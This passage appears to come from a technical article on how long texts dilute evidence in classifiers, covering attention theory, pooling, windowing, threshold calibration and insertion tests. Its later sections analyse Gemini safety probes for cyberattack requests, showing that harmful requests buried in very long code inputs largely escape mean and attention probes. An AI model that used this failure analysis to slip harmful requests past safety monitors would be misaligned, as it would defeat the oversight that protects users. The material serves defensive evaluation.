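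In a small experiment, researchers trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items, then tested it on larger sets. Accuracy fell early, from 98.6% at 16 items to 81.3% at 256, and then to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. Some of this decline may be due to close competitors rather than to weight spreading over irrelevant items, because a larger set drawn from the same distribution contains more items that are almost as large as the largest. Irrelevant text such as gardening news would compete less closely with the text of a password fraud.

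### One token's influence on a whole network

An earlier result by Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, covers the whole network instead of a single attention step. Replacing one token other than the last in a text of n tokens changes the network's final output by at most a constant divided by n, or O(1/n). The result assumes ordinary softmax attention with bounded logits, the same number of layers for any text length, and layers smooth enough to limit how much they magnify a small change.

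To prove this, we follow the change through the layers. In the first layer, the replaced token contributes to every other position with a weight of at most a constant divided by n, so the representation at each of those positions changes by at most order 1/n. In the next layer, each position receives another small contribution from the replaced token, plus an average of the changes at the other positions, which are also of order 1/n. The total change therefore stays of order 1/n, although the constant grows with every layer. Replacing tokens one at a time extends the result to a decisive passage of any fixed length.

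The constant is so large that the bound is of little use for real texts. If the logits lie between −2.5 and 2.5, the constant grows by a factor of at least 89,000 per layer, so with a dozen layers the bound allows a change of any size for a text of realistic length. Hahn points out that, for any maximum length, one can build a transformer that is perfectly accurate up to that length. Evidence from trained models, such as the recall that guardrail models lost in the *LongGuard* tests, is a better reason to expect trouble in practice.

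Hahn's bound also limits confidence rather than accuracy. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed this with a transformer they built by hand to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s begins with a 1. Its output is +½ or −½ multiplied by e^c / (e^c + n − 1), the weight from the table with c as the gap. The sign is always right, so the network classifies every string correctly at a threshold of 50%. But its probability approaches 50% as the string grows, so a spam filter that behaved this way and had a threshold of 60% would miss every long spam message.

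That design works only because the other symbols contribute exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak also considered a version in which every symbol counts towards one answer or the other, and the first symbol counts e^c times as much as any other. In a string of n symbols, if all the rest count towards the other answer, they outweigh the first once n − 1 exceeds e^c, and the answer becomes wrong. This version seems closer to what trained networks do. Transformers trained on strings of about ten symbols did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000.

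### Ways to keep attention focused

**Scaling with length.** Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply every attention logit by ln n. A gap of D becomes D ln n, and the weight of the leading token becomes

a = n^D / (n^D + n − 1)

With D = 1, this is just over one half at any length. With D = 2, it is 0.99 at 100 tokens and gets closer to 1 as the text gets longer, but with D = 0.5 it still falls to 0.01 at 10,000 tokens. So a gap is still required, but it no longer has to grow with the length of the text. The lemma of Veličković and colleagues no longer applies because the logits are no longer bounded.

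With this change, transformers trained on short strings classified strings of 1,000 symbols perfectly. The benefit in translation was smaller. In an English-to-Vietnamese system trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens, the scaling raised the standard quality score on longer sentences from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

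Logarithmic growth is the right rate in at least one broader setting. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found a sharp transition when the multiplier grows like ln n. If it grows more slowly, the representations of all tokens collapse towards one direction, and if it grows faster, each token attends only to itself, so no information passes between tokens. The paper uses this result to justify the logarithmic scaling in the Qwen language models and in YaRN, a method for extending the input length of existing models.

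Scaling does not help against distractors, however, because it widens every gap, including one in favour of the wrong token. Suppose a decisive token has a gap of 1 over ordinary filler and a distractor has a gap of 1.2. In a text of 10,000 tokens, scaling raises the distractor's weight from 1.2 times that of the decisive token to 6.3 times.

**Adjusting to the spread of the weights.** Veličković and colleagues tried a method that sharpens attention whenever the weights are too evenly spread. On the task of finding the largest item, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384. They describe the method as ad hoc and say their theorem still applies to it.

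**Hard attention.** A network can also give all the weight to the token with the highest logit. This avoids dilution completely but has the same weakness as taking the maximum. Hahn proved that, for any transformer of this kind, one can fix a small fraction of the input symbols so that they capture the attention and the output depends on only a limited number of the others, however long the input is. Such a transformer therefore cannot perform tasks in which every symbol matters, such as deciding whether the number of 1s is even. It can check whether a string contains a 0, because one head can look for a 0 and finding one is enough to decide the answer. The same is true of rules under which one passage suffices, as long as the network can recognise that passage.

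**Sparse attention.** A less drastic alternative is entmax, a replacement for softmax that gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero:

aᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The number α, which is greater than 1, controls how many tokens get zero weight. The formula sets the cut-off τ so that the weights add up to 1. With α = 2, each weight is zᵢ − τ, or zero if that is negative. Suppose again that one token's logit exceeds all the others by D. If D is at least 1, that token receives all the weight, regardless of the text's length. Under softmax, a gap of 1 would give the token a weight of 0.003 in a text of 1,000 tokens.

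*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of this. Adding a token always lowers the softmax weight of every other token, but under entmax it changes nothing if the new token's logit is low enough. Filler with a high logit still takes weight away from other tokens. Entmax can also ignore too much. With α = 2, any token whose logit is at least 1 below the highest gets zero weight, so a classifier looking for the forum's advertising ring might keep one of the three posts and drop the other two.

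To control this, Vasylenko and colleagues let each attention head learn how its sharpness should change with the length of the text. Their model, trained on sequences of 64 tokens, was 95.3% accurate at about 65,000 tokens on an artificial task of looking up values stored earlier in the sequence. They also reported better results than softmax in language modelling on long texts, but did not test document classifiers.

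### Why attention needs less signal than averaging

Barnfield and colleagues put attention through the same model in which the mean needed a signal proportional to √L. With a fixed number of decisive tokens, attention can reach an error rate approaching zero if θ stays above √(2 ln L) by some fixed percentage. The abstract describes this as logarithmic growth, but the theorem requires even less, only the square root of the logarithm. The difference is enormous for long texts:

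| Length L | √L, the growth needed by the mean | √(2 ln L), the threshold for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.3 |

Among L harmless tokens, the highest score produced by chance is roughly √(2 ln L). Attention can pick out a decisive token that scores above that level. When scores are averaged, the decisive token's score has to overcome the combined noise of all the tokens rather than the highest single value.

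This may seem to contradict the theorems about attention spreading out, and the square root may seem to conflict with the gap of ln n. The following calculation shows how they fit together. Let the attention logit be a token's score multiplied by a sharpness β. A decisive token then has a logit of about βθ. The logits of the harmless tokens vary, and the average of their exponentials is exp(β²/2), so together they contribute about L × exp(β²/2) to the softmax denominator. The decisive token outweighs them if

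βθ > ln L + β²/2

The best choice is β = θ, which turns the condition into θ > √(2 ln L), the threshold in the theorem. At that threshold, the logit gap βθ between the decisive token and a typical harmless one is 2 ln L. Identical filler required a gap of only about ln L; the extra ln L is needed because some harmless tokens score high by chance. The logit gap therefore grows as the logarithm of the length, but the signal in the text can grow more slowly because attention also gets sharper.

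The theorems also hold different things fixed. Hahn and Veličković and colleagues fix a network's weights and let the text grow, so the gap can't keep up with the length. Barnfield and colleagues choose the best weights for each length and let the signal grow too. A filter trained on short emails and then used on long ones is closer to the first case, and retraining it on long emails moves it towards the second. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider literature. The required scaling there is sometimes the logarithm of the length, sometimes the square root of that logarithm, and sometimes a power of the length. The paper attributes these differences to how the competing scores are distributed rather than to disagreement between the models.

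Attention works here partly because the tokens share a fixed total of weight, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. Veličković and colleagues list removing this constraint, so that each token's weight depends only on its own logit, as one way to keep attention from spreading out. But Barnfield and colleagues proved that a simple version of this, in which each token gets a weight between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with its logit, needs a signal of order √L, as the mean does. Harmless tokens no longer reduce the decisive token's weight, but they still get some weight themselves, so their noise accumulates.

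In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) found a similar advantage on a related task, predicting a number that depends on one token at a random position. Softmax attention with the best weights achieved the lowest possible error, while linear attention, whose attention weights rise in a straight line with the logits, did not. When both learned from a limited number of examples, softmax was no longer optimal but still did better than linear attention.

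Training may not find the right weights. In the set-up of Barnfield and colleagues, attention starts out uniform, so the first step of gradient descent learns from averages. After that step, the weights that produce the final score align only weakly with the pattern, and this alignment shrinks as 1/√L. Attention begins to favour some tokens only in the second step. This works well with enough examples, but for some settings of the training procedure the alignment has the wrong sign, so attention favours harmless tokens over decisive ones.

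### How averaging weakens training

Mean pooling therefore affects what a classifier learns as well as how it scores a text. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) studied this in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, using probes that detect factual errors in a language model's answers. Their probe converts the model's activations at each token into 256 learned features, each of which is zero when inactive. It then takes each feature's mean or maximum across the tokens and computes a weighted sum of the results.

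Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to its gradient, the effect that a small change in the weight has on the loss. Under mean pooling, each token's contribution to the gradient is divided by the number of tokens. Under maximum pooling, the token with the highest value of a feature passes on its full contribution. Fujikawa and Sato proved that, for the same text and the same weights,

(gradient length with maximum / gradient length with mean)² ≥ 1 / Σ πⱼαⱼ²κⱼ²

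Here αⱼ is the share of tokens on which feature j is active, and πⱼ is that feature's share of the squared gradient under maximum pooling. The correction κⱼ is 1 if the token with the highest value of feature j also has the longest activation vector among the active tokens, and larger otherwise. If every κⱼ is 1 and every feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, the gradient is at least 100 times as long under maximum pooling as under mean pooling.

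A feature that is active on every token, such as one that responds to a newsletter's style, does not necessarily lose anything by averaging. This suggests that a classifier with mean pooling may learn widespread genre cues faster than rare evidence, though Fujikawa and Sato did not test that. Their theorem compares single updates rather than whole training runs. They also trained with Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each weight's steps according to its recent gradients. This scaling may undo part of the difference.

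The maximum still did better in their experiments. They measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one. Across four sets of questions and three language models, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations, by an average of 1.5 to 2.1 points, depending on the language model. The answers were short, averaging 6 to 35 tokens. The advantage depended on learning the features first. When the researchers pooled the raw activations instead, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations.

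Taking the maximum of each feature also differs from taking the highest token score, because it can combine one feature from the start of a text with another from the end. Similarly, an image classifier might recognise a beach from sand in one part of a picture and water in another. Fujikawa and Sato compared their probe with HaMI, an earlier detector that scores tokens separately and averages the top tenth. Taking the maximum of each feature beat HaMI's basic version in all twelve combinations.

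On long answers, with a median of about 740 tokens, the maximum had an AUC of 0.783 against 0.759 for the mean with one language model, and both methods had an AUC of 0.739 with the other. One would expect the maximum to gain more over the mean on long answers, because a local error is a smaller share of the text. The labelling rule may be part of the reason it did not. An answer counted as wrong only if at least 10% of the names and other items checked in it were unsupported, so the label depended on a share, which an average measures more directly than a maximum does.

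## Splitting a long text and setting the threshold

Many encoders compute no scores beyond their 512th token, so pooling can't use anything after that point. For longer texts, a builder can cut off the end, split the text into separate or overlapping windows, or choose a model that accepts the whole text. The choice also affects the threshold, because each additional window a filter scores is another chance for a false alarm.

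### Cutting off the end

Truncation does little harm when texts are short or begin with the decisive passage. When it does harm, nothing in the output shows it. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, measured the effect of truncation in Laya, a version of ModernBERT that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya's standard limit of 512 tokens includes the question and the answer options, which leaves 444 to 485 tokens for the text. They took 177 short texts with known labels and placed each at various points in a document of 1,800 tokens, surrounded by irrelevant sentences.

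When the decisive text lay entirely beyond the cut, Laya answered 26.4% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored 27.0%, and always choosing the most common label would have scored 35.6%. Laya's average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had processed the decisive text. The software records when it truncates a document, but it does this even when the decisive text came before the cut. Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem, because none of the 1,221 test texts was long enough to reach the limit.

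Truncation can also affect one label more than the other. Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained classifiers to recognise sensitive documents among 16,000 US diplomatic cables. The median sensitive cable had 276 words and the median non-sensitive one 64, so a limit of 256 tokens cut text from most of the sensitive cables but far fewer of the others. The researchers noticed that the sensitive content tended to be near the beginning and the end. A system that took the first 256 and last 256 tokens did better than one that took the first 512. Taking both ends is a simple solution where documents have a predictable layout.

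### Splitting into windows

With windows, the classifier processes all of the text. As *A Survey on Long Text Modeling with Transformers* (2023) points out, the drawback is that the encoder can't connect words in different windows. A boundary may also cut the decisive passage in two. If windows of W tokens lie end to end, and a passage of d tokens can start anywhere, the chance that a boundary cuts it is

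(d − 1) / W

When a text is split into non-overlapping 512-token windows, the chance that a boundary cuts a given passage is 9.6% if the passage is 50 tokens long and 39% if it is 200. A cut does not always cause a miss, since half of a threat may be enough for the classifier to flag it.

Overlapping windows keep short passages whole. If each window is W tokens long and a new one starts every S tokens, neighbouring windows share W − S tokens, and any passage of up to W − S + 1 tokens fits entirely inside at least one window. In *Revisiting Transformer-based Models for Long Document Classification*, Dai, Darkner and colleagues (2022) took the first quarter of each window from the end of the previous one. With 512-token windows, this keeps passages of up to 129 tokens whole and requires about a third more computation than using no overlap. The overlap improved results on both hospital discharge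 summaries and European human rights cases.

The table compares the options for a text of 10,000 tokens and windows of 512 tokens. The last column gives the number of token pairs that one layer of full attention has to compare.

| Method | Windows | What happens to a 50-token passage at a random place | Token pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | Lost or cut about 95% of the time | 0.26 million |
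| Separate windows | 20 | Cut about one time in ten | 5.2 million |
| Windows overlapping by half | 39 | Whole in at least one window | 10.2 million |
| The whole text at once | 1 long one | Whole | 100 million |

Another way to avoid bad cuts is to put the boundaries between sentences. *An Exploration of Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Efficient Long Document Classification* (2022) puts as many whole sentences in each window as will fit. Splitting at paragraph breaks is less reliable. Dai and colleagues found that making each paragraph a window didn't help on the human rights cases and did much worse than equal-length windows on the discharge summaries. Their software truncated or padded every paragraph to the same length, which lost some text and wasted some space. They also found that the best window length depended on the dataset. Performance on the discharge summaries fell once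 windows exceeded 128 tokens, while the human rights cases benefited from longer ones.

Overlapping the windows does not help when the evidence is spread over a distance longer than a window. In the bank-question scheme, the three requests might be thousands of tokens apart, so no window contains more than one of them and the highest window score stays low. Dai and colleagues addressed this with a second, smaller transformer that combines the vectors of all the windows. *Periscope* (2026) offers some evidence from document search, a related task. Scoring each piece of a document alone gave a ranking quality of 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1, and using smaller pieces did not change this. Adding samples taken at regular intervals across the whole document raised it to 0.637.

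Combining more windows can also bring dilution back. When Zainab and colleagues replaced the first and last windows with four windows covering more of each cable, recall fell by about 2 points, to 89.75%. Their system updates each window's representation with information from the others. With four windows, that information is an average of three others instead of coming from just one, and the researchers think the averaging diluted evidence confined to one place.

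If the label depends on an average over the text, splitting matters much less. *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) used ModernBERT to estimate the political positions of party manifestos from chunks of different sizes, then averaged the chunk estimates for each manifesto. The mean squared error for whole manifestos was 0.006 with chunks of 100 sentences and 0.007 to 0.009 with single sentences.

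### Processing the whole text at once

A longer input limit removes the boundaries between pieces, but a model may not make good use of the extra text. When Khan and T raised Laya's limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by only 6.2 points. Irrelevant text lowered the released model's score even well within the original limit, from 60.5% when the decisive text came first to 38.4% when 100 tokens of office notices came before it.

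Training on long documents helped. Khan and T trained one version of Laya on short texts and another on the same texts plus copies placed inside office notices. Raising the limit to 2,048 tokens improved the second version by 21.6 points. When the decisive text was within the limit, the second version beat the short-text version by 27.6 points with office notices as filler, but by only 13.2 points with encyclopedia sentences. With texts from Laya's other tasks as filler, it did 2 points worse than the short-text version, which could be chance. So the model had partly learned to ignore one kind of filler rather than irrelevant text in general. The documents were artificial and only one model was tested, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other documents or models.

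For the released model, splitting the text into 312-token windows scored 7.8 points higher than using the 2,048-token limit, but it required six to eleven runs of the model per text. Long inputs are also slow to process. Eight texts that filled the limit took 206 milliseconds at 512 tokens and 2,971 milliseconds at 4,096, about 14 times as long for eight times the text.

### The false alarms of many windows

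Under a one-passage rule, the natural procedure is to flag a text if any of its windows scores above the threshold. A harmless text then goes unflagged only if every window does. If each of n windows has a false alarm rate of p, and the windows are independent, the false alarm rate for the text is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per window | 1 window | 10 windows | 100 windows | 1,000 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
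| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

To find the rate each window must have, we solve for p:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

To keep the total false alarm rate at 1% over 100 windows, the rate per window, p, must be about 0.01%. This requires a much stricter threshold than for a single window, which lowers recall. Suppose the scores of harmless windows follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of windows with a decisive passage follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. A false alarm rate of 1% per window puts the threshold at 2.33, and the filter catches 95% of the decisive windows. A rate of 0.01% puts it at 3.72, and the filter catches 61%.

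One of the systems that Zainab and colleagues tested used only two windows, flagging a cable if either the first or the last looked sensitive. Recall rose from 91.5% with the first window alone to 92.9% with both, but precision fell from 89.4% to 86.9%.

### When windows are correlated

The formula assumes that windows are independent, but overlapping windows share text. If the word "password" causes a false alarm in one window, it will probably cause one in the next window too. Two false alarms on the same text have no more effect than one, so the total false alarm rate grows more slowly than the formula predicts.

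Particle physicists have the same problem when they search a range of energies for an unexplained excess of events. In *On the significance in signal search through the "sliding window" algorithm*, Ranucci simulated a range that 25 non-overlapping windows would cover and scanned it with 193 overlapping ones. The highest count in any window behaved roughly as if there had been 77 independent windows. The overlapping windows therefore raised the risk of a false alarm, but by much less than 193 independent windows would have.

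The theory of extreme values has a measure for this, the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1. *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications* (2020) explains that the maximum of n correlated scores grows like the maximum of θn independent ones, and that high scores come in clusters with an average size of 1/θ. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) credits the definition to the statistician Leadbetter. An approximate false alarm rate for the text is then

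P ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^(θn)

Ranucci's simulation corresponds to a θ of about 0.4. With that value, 100 windows at 0.1% each would give a total of 3.9% instead of 9.5%. The right θ for a text filter depends on the overlap and the classifier, so it has to be measured.

Windows from the same document are also correlated because they share a subject and a style. Suppose 2% of harmless documents are newsletters about online safety, and each of their windows has a 50% chance of a false alarm, while other documents never cause one. The average false-alarm rate per window is then 1%, and the formula predicts that the filter would flag 63% of harmless documents with 100 windows. It actually flags 2%, but this overall rate does not show that it flags practically every newsletter about online safety.

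Whatever the correlation between windows, the total false-positive rate can't exceed n × p. An operator who needs a guarantee can therefore divide the acceptable total by the number of windows, but the resulting threshold may be stricter than necessary. Measuring the rate on whole texts is usually better. The operator runs the complete procedure on harmless documents of a given length, records the highest window score for each, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of the documents exceed it. This accounts for every kind of correlation present in the sample.

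### A threshold for each length

When a classifier takes the highest score, false alarms tend to become more common in longer texts. When it averages over tokens, the opposite can happen, because the average of a few tokens varies more than the average of many. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked this out for detectors of machine-written text. Suppose the threshold gives a false alarm rate of α on texts of n₀ tokens, and human-written texts have the same average score at every length. The standard deviation of the score is proportional to 1/√n, so the false alarm rate at length n is

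α(n) = 1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀))

Φ is again the normal distribution function, and z is the number of standard deviations that gives a false alarm rate of α at the original length (2.33 for 1%). A threshold with a 1% false alarm rate at 200 tokens has a rate of 5% at 100 tokens and 12.2% at 50.

Real detectors don't all behave this way. Janga and Zhan set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate at 200 tokens and applied them to shorter human-written passages. Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models, flagged 16.7% of passages at 50 tokens and 29.4% at 10. A simpler detector, which uses the average log-probability of the tokens under one model, flagged only 1.0% at 10 tokens, but it also lost most of its detections. Short human-written text scores lower on average on this detector, and that drop outweighed the effect of the wider spread in scores. An operator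 therefore can't predict from a formula alone whether the error rate will rise or fall.

Their remedy is to calibrate separately for each length. For a new text, the operator counts how many of m human-written texts of similar length have a score at least as high. If the count is k, then

p = (1 + k) / (m + 1)

The filter flags the text if p is no larger than the acceptable false alarm rate. The smallest possible p is 1/(m + 1), so a 1% rate requires at least 99 calibration texts in every length band, and a 0.1% rate requires 999. With a target of 5%, this method kept the average false alarm rate over 300 random divisions of the data between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length. Wide bands worked less well. A single threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens gave Binoculars a false alarm rate of 10.6% for the shortest passages and 1.4% for the longest.

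*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports a similar gain for detectors of machine-written Kazakh. A threshold set on full-length texts flagged 5.6% of 50-word human-written excerpts. A threshold set on 50-word excerpts flagged only 1.5% and still caught 79.4% of the machine-written ones. The paper recommends that tools report each score with the error rate for texts of that length.

Calibrating the threshold can't make up for the lack of evidence in a short text. At a 5% false alarm rate, Binoculars caught 59.1% of machine-written passages that were 200 tokens long, but only 10.5% of those that were 10 tokens long. Janga and Zhan suggest giving no verdict at lengths where recall is below a chosen minimum. If that minimum is 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens meets it. Matching the threshold to the text's length also doesn't correct for the kind of text. At 50 tokens, a single threshold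 for the log-probability detector flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news.

### Training on more windows than fit in memory

Training is harder than scoring, because gradient descent needs the intermediate results of the network's calculation. Storing them for a thousand windows can exceed the memory of the hardware. MIL-BERT, the system that classified news sources from bags of excerpts, avoids this by processing the text twice:

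1. The software cuts the text into overlapping excerpts, usually of 256 tokens, with a new one starting every 64 tokens.
2. In the first pass, the encoder processes every excerpt without storing anything for the gradients. A linear layer gives each excerpt one score per label.
3. For each label, the software selects the excerpt with the highest score.
4. In the second pass, the encoder processes only the selected excerpts again, this time storing its intermediate results. Their scores become the scores of the whole text, and gradient descent adjusts the weights.

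This gives the same gradient as keeping everything, because a small change in the weights affects a maximum only through the item that has the highest score:

∇ max(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) = ∇f(x*)

Here x* is the excerpt with the highest score. The other excerpts would have contributed zero, so their results do not need to be stored. However, the method requires both passes to select the same excerpts.

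Cadigan and colleagues used the method on collections of tweets with a median length of about 84,000 tokens, or roughly 1,300 excerpts. With eight labels, at most eight of these excerpts enter the second pass. Memory use depends on the number of selected excerpts, but computing time still grows with the length of the text. One training step on a million-token text took nearly 100 seconds.

The table shows some of the results. For the first five tasks, the comparison is the best earlier system they cite. For the last two, it is plain BERT, an older encoder, with each text cut to its first 512 tokens.

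| Task | Measure | MIL-BERT | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger warnings for stories | F1 | 0.37 | 0.352 |
| Author's gender, from tweets | F1 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Author's occupation, from tweets | F1 | 0.549 | 0.515 |
| Author's age, from tweets | F1 | 0.571 | 0.618 |
| Author's fame, from tweets | F1 | 0.43 | 0.551 |
| Topic of newsgroup posts | Accuracy | 85.25% | 84.79% |
| Subjects of EU legal acts | F1 | 69.21% | 73.09% |

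MIL-BERT did well on tasks where one excerpt can be enough to determine the label. A phrase like "my husband" is strong evidence of an author's gender, and a story needs a warning for violence if one scene is violent. Cadigan and colleagues suggest that age and fame are harder because no short excerpt reveals them.

The loss on legal texts has at least two possible causes. The median legal act had 544 tokens, so BERT's limit removed very little from a typical one. Each of the 4,271 possible labels also needed its own excerpt, and the researchers shortened the excerpts to 64 tokens to save memory. A legal act's subject may not be clear from so little text.

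The BERT figures come from *Efficient Classification of Long Documents Using Transformers* (Park, Vyas and Shah, 2022), which benchmarks truncation against several ways of handling longer texts. No method was best on every dataset. Longformer, an encoder that accepts 4,096 tokens, had the highest accuracy on partisan news (95.7%, against 92.0% for truncated BERT) but an F1 of only 54.5% on the legal acts.

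### Trained on short texts, tested on very long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) contains the clearest comparison of pooling rules on long inputs. It describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using the activations of one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that receives the requests.

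The training set had 3,175 items: 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 short harmless ones and 41 harmful conversations. The short harmful requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens each. The harmless long inputs in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly program code. The harmful long inputs were also largely code, with a harmful request in a small part of each. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They also used this set, which contained only short prompts, to choose the threshold.

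The rolling-window probe takes an attention-weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The maximum probe in the table has 20 heads, each of which scores tokens differently. It takes each head's highest score from anywhere in the text and adds the 20 results.

| Classifier | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless short inputs flagged | Weighted error |
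|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-window probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% | 2.64% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 1.12% | 38.14% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.06% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.04% |

The mean probe failed, as dilution predicts, since a harmful request of 100 tokens makes up only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token input. The attention probe did little better. It missed most of the harmful long inputs and flagged 0.0% of the harmless ones, which contradicts the paper's description of it as flagging too many long inputs.

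Taking the highest score is risky on long text, as the 20-head maximum probe shows. It flagged about 1% of harmless short inputs, which would look acceptable in a test that used only short text. But a very long input produces more high scores by chance, and the probe adds together the highest score from each of its 20 heads. The rolling-window probe requires high scores from several neighbouring tokens, and its false alarm rate rose only from 0.7% to 1.23%.

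Some of these failures may come from the thresholds rather than the probes. The researchers had no long inputs when they chose the thresholds. A higher threshold for long inputs would reduce the maximum probe's false alarms, while the attention probe's threshold could be lowered. The published error rates don't show how much either change would help.

The weighted error combines nine test sets in one figure. The researchers gave false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on legitimate security questions a weight of 2. The published figures match the following calculation, in which each letter is an average over the test sets of its kind:

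weighted error = (50A + 5M + 2B) / 57

For the rolling-window probe, the average false alarm rate on ordinary requests (A) is about 0.97%, the average miss rate (M) is 16.5%, and the average false alarm rate on security questions (B) is 9.1%. Together these give a weighted error of 2.6%. There are two sets of ordinary requests and five sets of harmful ones, so one percentage point of false alarms on long inputs counts as much as 25 points of misses on them. The attention probe therefore has a fairly low weighted error even though it misses 88% of harmful long inputs, because those misses add only about 1.5 points. A company that handles mostly harmless requests may want these weights, but someone choosing a filter for long documents should look at the separate error rates.

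Training on long inputs also solved the problem for the attention probe, but it required 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones. The activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory, so the software had to keep moving them in and out. The rolling-window probe had nearly the same weighted error without any long training data. It beat the ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of statistical resamplings, but the study could not determine which of the best few designs was best.

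The rolling window's advantage depends on the labelling rule. McKenzie and colleagues, who introduced this kind of probe, found that it did worse than the mean and attention probes at detecting high-stakes conversations. They think this is because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on public datasets with similar training and test texts, where the ordinary attention probe was among the best.

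### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A prompted language model had the lowest weighted error in the table, but running one on every request takes a lot of compute. A cascade runs the probe first, which takes much less compute, and uses the language model only when the probe is uncertain. The probe classifies a request as harmless if its score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if its score is above an upper one. The language model decides the cases in between.

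Kramár and colleagues combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and obtained a lower weighted error than with Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. This best combination passes 8% of requests to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The margins of error overlap for most of the combinations they tried, and they compared thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best one look better than it is, so the large saving is more certain than the small improvement in accuracy.

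McKenzie and colleagues found a similar saving with another design. They ranked texts by probe score, passed those closest to the middle to a language model, and averaged its scores with the probe's. Using a trained 8-billion-parameter model on 40% of the texts this way worked as well as using it alone on all of them. A cascade can even outperform both the probe and the language model, because they make different mistakes.

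A cascade doesn't correct the probe's confident mistakes. If the first stage is a mean probe, a long harmful text can score below the lower threshold, and the language model never receives it. If 88% of long harmful texts fall below that threshold, the cascade can catch at most 12% of them, however good the language model is. The operator therefore needs to check the lower threshold on long harmful texts as well as short ones.

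The second stage must also handle long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the harmful long inputs, but Flash Lite, a cheaper model from the same family, missed 55.41%. On short harmful requests they missed 8.58% and 11.37%, so a test on short text would have shown little of the difference.

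## Measuring how far inserted text changes the decision

An insertion test checks directly for weaknesses that don't show up on short test texts, such as Flash Lite's weakness on long inputs. The tester takes labelled passages, adds text that should not affect their labels, and compares the classifier's answers with and without the addition.

### Designing an insertion test

The test suits labelling rules under which one positive passage makes the whole text positive, since under other rules added text can change the correct label. The test needs negative passages as well as positive ones, because a classifier that flagged every long text would have perfect recall. The tester first runs the classifier on each passage alone. If it misses 30% of the positive passages, filler can cause new misses only among the other 70%.

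The filler must be neutral, so the tester also runs the classifier on the filler alone to check that it isn't flagged. This check also removes harmless text that the classifier would wrongly flag, such as an encyclopedia article about a murder trial, so the test will show fewer false alarms than ordinary use. A second set of filler, which people have read but no classifier has screened, gives a fairer estimate of the false alarm rate.

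Harmless filler can change what a passage means, as when added text reveals that a threat is a line from a play. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, automatically checked for this when they added irrelevant context to exam questions. A separate classifier compared each lengthened question with the original, and they discarded the lengthened question if its meaning had shifted or it exceeded a set multiple of the original length. They searched for the most damaging additions, so their results don't show the effect of ordinary filler.

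The tester then varies one property at a time. Length and share are hard to separate because a passage of d words in a text of L words has a share of d/L, so lengthening the text around the passage changes both. The table shows some ways to arrange the test for the 20-word mailbox fraud.

| What varies | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length and share together | Passage, relative position, kind of filler | One fraud in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words |
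| Length | Share | Enough copies of the fraud to fill a fifth of each text |
| Share | Length | 1, 5 or 25 copies in 1,000 words |
| Position | Passage, length, filler | The fraud at the start, in the middle or at the end |
| Similarity | Passage, length, position | Gardening news, or a bank's advice on passwords |

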